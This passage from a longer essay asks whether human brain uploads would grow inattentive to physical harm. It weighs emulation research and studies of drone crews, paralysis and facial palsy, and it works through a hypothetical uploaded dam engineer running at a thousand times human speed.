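Human brain emulation is a long way off. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour at some chosen level of detail. A model that only matches the behaviour is a simulation. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's opinions but, if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, would probably invent one. The largest piece of human brain that scientists had mapped down to its synapses by then was about a cubic millimetre, and they had fully checked only 104 of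 its roughly 16,000 neurons.

In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest complete brain map so far, that of a male fruit fly. Even a complete map omits a great deal, such as the exact strength of each connection. A neuroscientist quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information to simulate a brain.

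In March 2026 Eon Systems showed a model of a fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, steering a simulated body. The fly walks towards virtual food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Andregg calls it "a real uploaded animal". In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a survey of the many virtual flies that people posted online that September, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) says "we have not uploaded flies". Mineault has the stronger case, since Andregg himself says that the fly cannot form long-term memories. A person copied to that standard could do harm and not remember it the next day.

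### The worry in four premises

The worry about uploads is easier to test as an explicit argument:

1. A faithful upload begins with the moral dispositions of the person it copies.
2. It can perceive and affect the physical world only through channels.
3. Acting on people through channels weakens attention to the harm one does them.
4. Nothing in an upload's life restores that attention.
5. Therefore an upload will become less attentive to physical harm, however decent the original person was.

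If an upload is faithful, the premise about its starting dispositions is true by definition, but it is hard to know whether a particular upload is faithful. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which biological details matter, and that most models leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Some of these chemicals, such as dopamine and oxytocin, also affect motivation and attachment. An upload could therefore remember everyone it had loved and still respond weakly to their pain, and its makers would miss the fault if they tested only memory and skill.

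A faithful copy may not be reassuring either. *3. Uploading*, an essay in a series on AI and ethics, points out that having human desires, as Joseph Stalin did, is very different from caring about other people's desires. If a person was careless about strangers on a screen before the scan, the upload will be too.

Dispositions are also tendencies to react to circumstances, and uploading changes a person's circumstances. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* requires an emulation to behave "truly as a human", but allows it to behave as a human would if they were running as a program. If living as software makes decent people careless about real harms, a perfect copy of a decent person will grow careless too, and it will still meet this requirement.

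McKeown's *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings* gives a philosophical reason to expect some change. He argues that a being's physical form shapes its options, and through them its preferences and values. One of his two main examples is Samantha, the operating system in the film *Her*, who has hundreds of love affairs at once and cannot make her human partner understand why this takes nothing from him. This fictional example can only illustrate the argument.

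A virtual reality study cited by Linssen and Lemmens gives the idea some support. People in the study adjusted their behaviour to fit the appearance of the body they had been given. Locked-in syndrome also provides evidence. People with the syndrome can think normally but cannot speak or move, except usually to move their eyes up and down. According to *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, about 36 per cent of healthy people said they would want doctors to withdraw treatment if they were locked in, and another 39 per cent were unsure. People who live with the syndrome rate their quality of life much better than those answers suggest. Some of them may have changed what they value, or the healthy people may have been bad at imagining the condition. Neither explanation implies that locked-in people care less about others.

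### Eyes are channels too

An upload's defender can reply that everyone perceives the world through signals. Linssen and Lemmens say that the brain "can perceive only indirectly", because it receives only electrical pulses from the eyes, ears and other senses. If perceiving people through signals were enough to make someone indifferent to them, everyone would be indifferent to other people.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks mediation is harmful in itself. But it doesn't show that an upload's channels would be as dependable as eyes, because people could cut, edit or ignore them far more easily. The company that ran the dam could disconnect the engineer's cameras. Its software could remove the tents from her view and fill in the grass, leaving no sign of the change. She could also switch off the feed herself and remain in a complete and pleasant world, whereas someone who shuts their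 eyes beside a drowning man can still hear him and is still on the same riverbank.

Biological senses have some of these weaknesses. People look away, as Havinskyi did when he avoided his victims' faces, and other people deceive them. But a person on the riverbank can walk round the tents, call out and touch the canvas, and no one else controls everything that person sees, hears and feels. An upload could regain some of this security by using several cameras owned by different organisations. If one camera showed tents and another showed an empty field, the engineer would know something was wrong. She might even be harder to fool than someone with one pair of eyes.

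Someone could edit the engineer's mind instead of the feed, and extra cameras would not help with that. Linssen and Lemmens quote the emulation researcher Anders Sandberg's warning that anybody with access to the computer could erase or change an emulation's mental states. If somebody reduced the engineer's concern for strangers, she would see the tents clearly and still open the gates.

She might also make the change herself, since Andregg lists being "editable" among an upload's advantages. Suppose she drowned someone by mistake and could not stop thinking about it. She would be tempted to turn down her guilt, and a humane doctor might even recommend it. Bandura's mechanisms of moral disengagement require people to find excuses for what they do, but an upload could reduce her guilt without one. This danger may be greater than any that comes from screens.

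### What the studies of drones and experiments support

The evidence supports the claim that some channels weaken some parts of moral engagement, but acting through a channel does not always weaken attention to harm. Some drone crews argued against orders to strike because of what they saw on a screen, and others were haunted by it afterwards. The ladybird experiments suggest that a video link makes killing less upsetting, but it is uncertain whether it makes people kill more. Whether an upload's moral engagement would weaken depends on its particular channel, which nobody has built.

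Eon's fly illustrates one way to build a bad channel. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the model has a working visual system whose activity passes into the rest of the brain, but calls this activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because what the fly sees has little influence on what its body does. A fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands down from the brain, but the team uses only a few of them and chose by hand how strongly each signal should affect the fly's movements.

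A human upload's interface could also let her see things she can't act on. The engineer might have a clear view of the campsite and a lever for the gates, but no telephone. She would notice the campers and care about them, but have no way to warn them.

The drone and laboratory studies are also limited because everyone in them had a body that could react, like the sensor operator whose heart pounded during the motorbike strike. If concern for others depends partly on such reactions, an upload without a simulated heart and lungs could lose some of that concern, and these studies would not show it.

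### People who have lost movement or feeling

People with locked-in syndrome come closest to an upload's situation, because those who communicate through a computer do almost everything through an interface. Maciejewicz (2022), in *Neuroscience of consciousness in the locked-in syndrome*, reports that their inner experiences are poorly understood and that nobody has a systematic way to describe them. No study appears to have examined how attentive they are to harm they might cause, but a 2010 study by Francesca Pistoia and colleagues found that they had trouble recognising negative facial expressions.

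Paralysis may not be the cause of that trouble. Moro, Scandola and Aglioti (2022) explain in *What the study of spinal cord injured patients can tell us* that locked-in syndrome usually comes from brainstem damage, which may also disrupt connections elsewhere in the brain. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, raises the same problem because it often affects thinking too. *Unraveling Moral Reasoning in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* suggests that flattened emotions and difficulty recognising other people's feelings may affect how patients judge moral situations, but the study was small.

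Moro and colleagues prefer to study spinal cord injuries, which cut off feeling and movement below the injury but leave the brain intact. *Cognitive and Emotional Empathy in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury* (Guadagni, Sarà and colleagues, 2019) compared 20 people with such injuries, mostly in the neck, with 20 people without them. The researchers expected the injured group to show less empathy. Participants looked at photographs of people in pleasant, neutral and unpleasant scenes, and rated how strongly they felt about the person and how calm or aroused the picture made them.

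The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. On a separate questionnaire, the injured group described themselves as better at seeing another person's point of view, averaging 24.6 points compared with 21.2. Guadagni and colleagues suggest that people who receive less feedback from their bodies may rely more on deliberately working out what someone else feels. An upload might also rely more on this kind of reasoning.

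An upload could live for a very long time, so it matters whether empathy fades over time. The longer ago people had been injured, the less they responded to the pleasant photographs (a correlation of about −0.67). Their responses to the unpleasant ones, which matter more for noticing harm, did not fall significantly, but a study of only 20 people could have missed a moderate decline. Each person was also tested only once, so those injured decades ago may always have differed from the others. All of them could still feel their own faces and meet the people around them in person, which an upload might not be able to do.

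Bodily signals may affect how people feel about a moral decision more than they affect the decision itself. *Interoceptive Accuracy Did Not Affect Moral Decision-Making* reports that how accurately people sensed signals from inside their bodies made no difference to their moral choices, but did affect how much they regretted them. An upload without a heartbeat might therefore hold back from harm as often as the original person would have, but feel less about its choices later. This is a guess, because everyone in the study had a heartbeat, however accurately they sensed it.

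The newest evidence comes from *Facial palsy reveals the sensorimotor contribution to facial-emotion recognition* (Sessa, Schiano Lomoriello and colleagues, 2026), a study of 15 people with Moebius syndrome, which paralyses the face from birth, and 19 people whose faces became paralysed later. Both groups tried to identify emotions in clear expressions posed by trained actors and in harder-to-read spontaneous ones. The table gives the correlation between how much facial movement people had and how well they did.

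| Group | Clear expressions | Ambiguous expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed from birth | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Paralysed later in life | 0.41 (not significant) | 0.60 |

Sessa and colleagues think that moving one's own face in early life teaches the brain what expressions look like. Someone whose face becomes paralysed later keeps that knowledge and can use it to read a clear smile or scowl. When an expression is ambiguous, the brain also draws on the person's own facial movements, so facial paralysis at any age makes these expressions harder to read. The result for ambiguous faces seems fairly reliable because it appeared in both groups. The evidence that early life matters is weaker, because the difference between 0.62 and 0.41 could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

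If the explanation is right, an upload copied from an adult would keep what the adult's brain had learned from having a face. It might still misread a frightened person who was trying to look calm, unless its makers gave it a simulated face that it could move and feel. Linssen and Lemmens also imagine minds that grow from a simulated embryo. Such a mind could have trouble even with obvious expressions if it had no face to move in childhood. Reading expressions is only the first part of moral engagement. Confidence tricksters, for example, are often excellent at it and still harm people.

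### What could keep an upload's attention alive

The premise that nothing in an upload's life would restore its attention to harm is the easiest of the four to refute, because one counterexample would be enough. Comparing an upload with a drone pilot suggests several possible counterexamples and some new dangers.

Unlike a Reaper pilot, the engineer at the dam never goes home to physical people after a shift. But no study has shown that going home keeps drone crews attentive, and Enemark and Bandura disagree about how the commute affects them. The engineer could also telephone her sister, who still has a biological body and lives in the valley. A weekly conversation may keep the engineer more attentive than the drive home keeps a pilot who talks to nobody about his work.

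She would also be physically safer than most people. If a flood destroyed a robot she was controlling, she would lose only the robot. Like a drone crew in Nevada, she would have less fear to cloud her judgement. She could still be harmed, because she would depend on a computer, its electricity supply and the people who maintained both. That dependence gives her a selfish reason to care about some of the physical world, such as power stations and technicians, but not about the campers.

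Linssen and Lemmens note that an upload restored from an old backup would lose every memory it had formed since. If the engineer drowned someone on Tuesday and her employer restored her from Monday's backup, she could read about the death but would not remember causing it. She might accept responsibility, as people do for things they did when drunk, but she would be unlikely to be haunted by it. An armed force could deliberately produce a similar result by sending a copy of an operator to carry out a strike and then deleting the copy. The surviving operator would have no memory of the strike to trouble her.

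Her virtual home could also change what she regards as real life. Dawtry and colleagues found that people distance themselves from innocent victims as if the victims belonged to a different world. The drowned campers would literally belong to a different world from the engineer's. If her friends fall off virtual roofs and get up unhurt, she may also gradually stop being alarmed by the sight of someone falling. She would see both worlds through the same simulated eyes, so to feel alarmed she would have to remember which one she was looking at. Her software could mark physical people with a coloured outline, but that might make them look like objects in a game.

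*3. Uploading* argues that virtual luxury would not end anyone's interest in the physical world. Would-be dictators want power over other people as well as palaces, and many uploaded people would still have biological relatives to provide for. That seems right about dictators, but someone can pay close attention to people without caring what happens to them, as Stalin did with those he ordered killed.

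The engineer's memories are a better reason for hope. She once had a body, and she may remember swallowing river water as a child and being unable to breathe. Such memories can supply what a channel leaves out. When Lee smelled burnt flesh in Nevada, the smell came from his memory of a military hospital. But that memory was only 13 years old, and nobody knows whether a memory of drowning would still affect her as strongly after three hundred years.

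An upload's senses could also be much richer than a drone crew's. The engineer might hear through every microphone in the valley and feel the temperature of the water on her skin. She would then know more about the campers than any human dam keeper could. But she might find this exhausting and use software to filter what she sensed, and whom she noticed would then depend on the filter.

The most dependable remedy may be for the valley's government to require the uploaded engineer to spend one month a year there in a robot body, meeting the people who live below the dam and answering their questions. If this worked, it would show that an upload's attention to physical harm doesn't have to fade. We could then conclude only that it may fade if nobody maintains it. That is still worth worrying about, since the government could abolish the rule and the engineer's employer might prefer her to spend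 the month working.

### A thousand times faster

An upload might also think much faster than a human being. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines a society in which a typical emulation runs at about a thousand times human speed. Events in the physical world would then seem to last a thousand times longer. The calculation is simple:

felt time = speed × clock time.

A half-second delay would feel like 500 seconds, or 8 minutes and 20 seconds. Other events stretch in the same way.

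| Event | Clock time | Felt time at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| One update between the brain and body of Eon's fly | 15 milliseconds | 15 seconds |
| Delay on a slow video link | 0.5 seconds | 8 minutes 20 seconds |
| A missile's flight | 30 seconds | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| A working shift | 8 hours | 333 days |
| Following one person | 2 weeks | 38 years |

Running faster would give an upload time to reflect. Suppose the engineer has just opened the gates when she spots a tent that the water will reach in 30 seconds. At her speed, she has more than eight hours to think of a way to save the people inside. She could consult colleagues who run at the same speed and sleep on the decision. This would be a real advantage, because some of the worst moments drone crews describe happened too fast for them to think.

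She would have more time to think but hardly any more information. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second would give her 900 pictures in those eight hours, one every 33 seconds, and a human dam keeper would see the same 900. She could study each picture more carefully, but if it showed only a warm smudge, another hour of study would not tell her whether the smudge was a child. Phoning the campsite to ask would take at least ten seconds, which to her is nearly three hours.

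She might also have a weaker sense of acting at all. After she pulled the lever, more than eight minutes would pass before she saw the gate begin to move, and by then she might be thinking about something else. Linssen and Lemmens would expect a delay like that to destroy any sense of being at the dam. Didion and colleagues found that people felt less control over the last step in a short chain of events lasting seconds. Nobody can yet test whether the feeling depends on clock time or on felt time. If it depends on felt time, opening the gates might feel like posting a letter, though she would still know that she had caused the flood.

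She would find it hard to recognise physical people as people. A camper who took one second to cry "Stop!" would seem to her to take almost 17 minutes, and anyone running for higher ground would look motionless. Some evidence suggests that this matters. In 2007 the psychologists Carey Morewedge, Jesse Preston and Daniel Wegner reported that people saw more of a mind in animals, robots and cartoon figures that moved at roughly human speed than in ones that moved much faster or slower. Software could speed up a recording of the camper until he seemed to move and speak normally, but only after he had finished speaking.

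Some British pilots watched the same person for weeks. To an upload running a thousand times faster than a human brain, two weeks would feel like 38 years, and no upload would watch anyone for that long. It would leave the watching to a program and look only when the program raised an alarm, so it would miss the rest of the person's life.

The engineer could avoid most of these problems by slowing down to human speed whenever she dealt with physical people and speeding up again when she needed to think. But her friends at home would carry on at a thousand times that speed, so she would miss nearly six weeks of their company during an hour's conversation with the campers.
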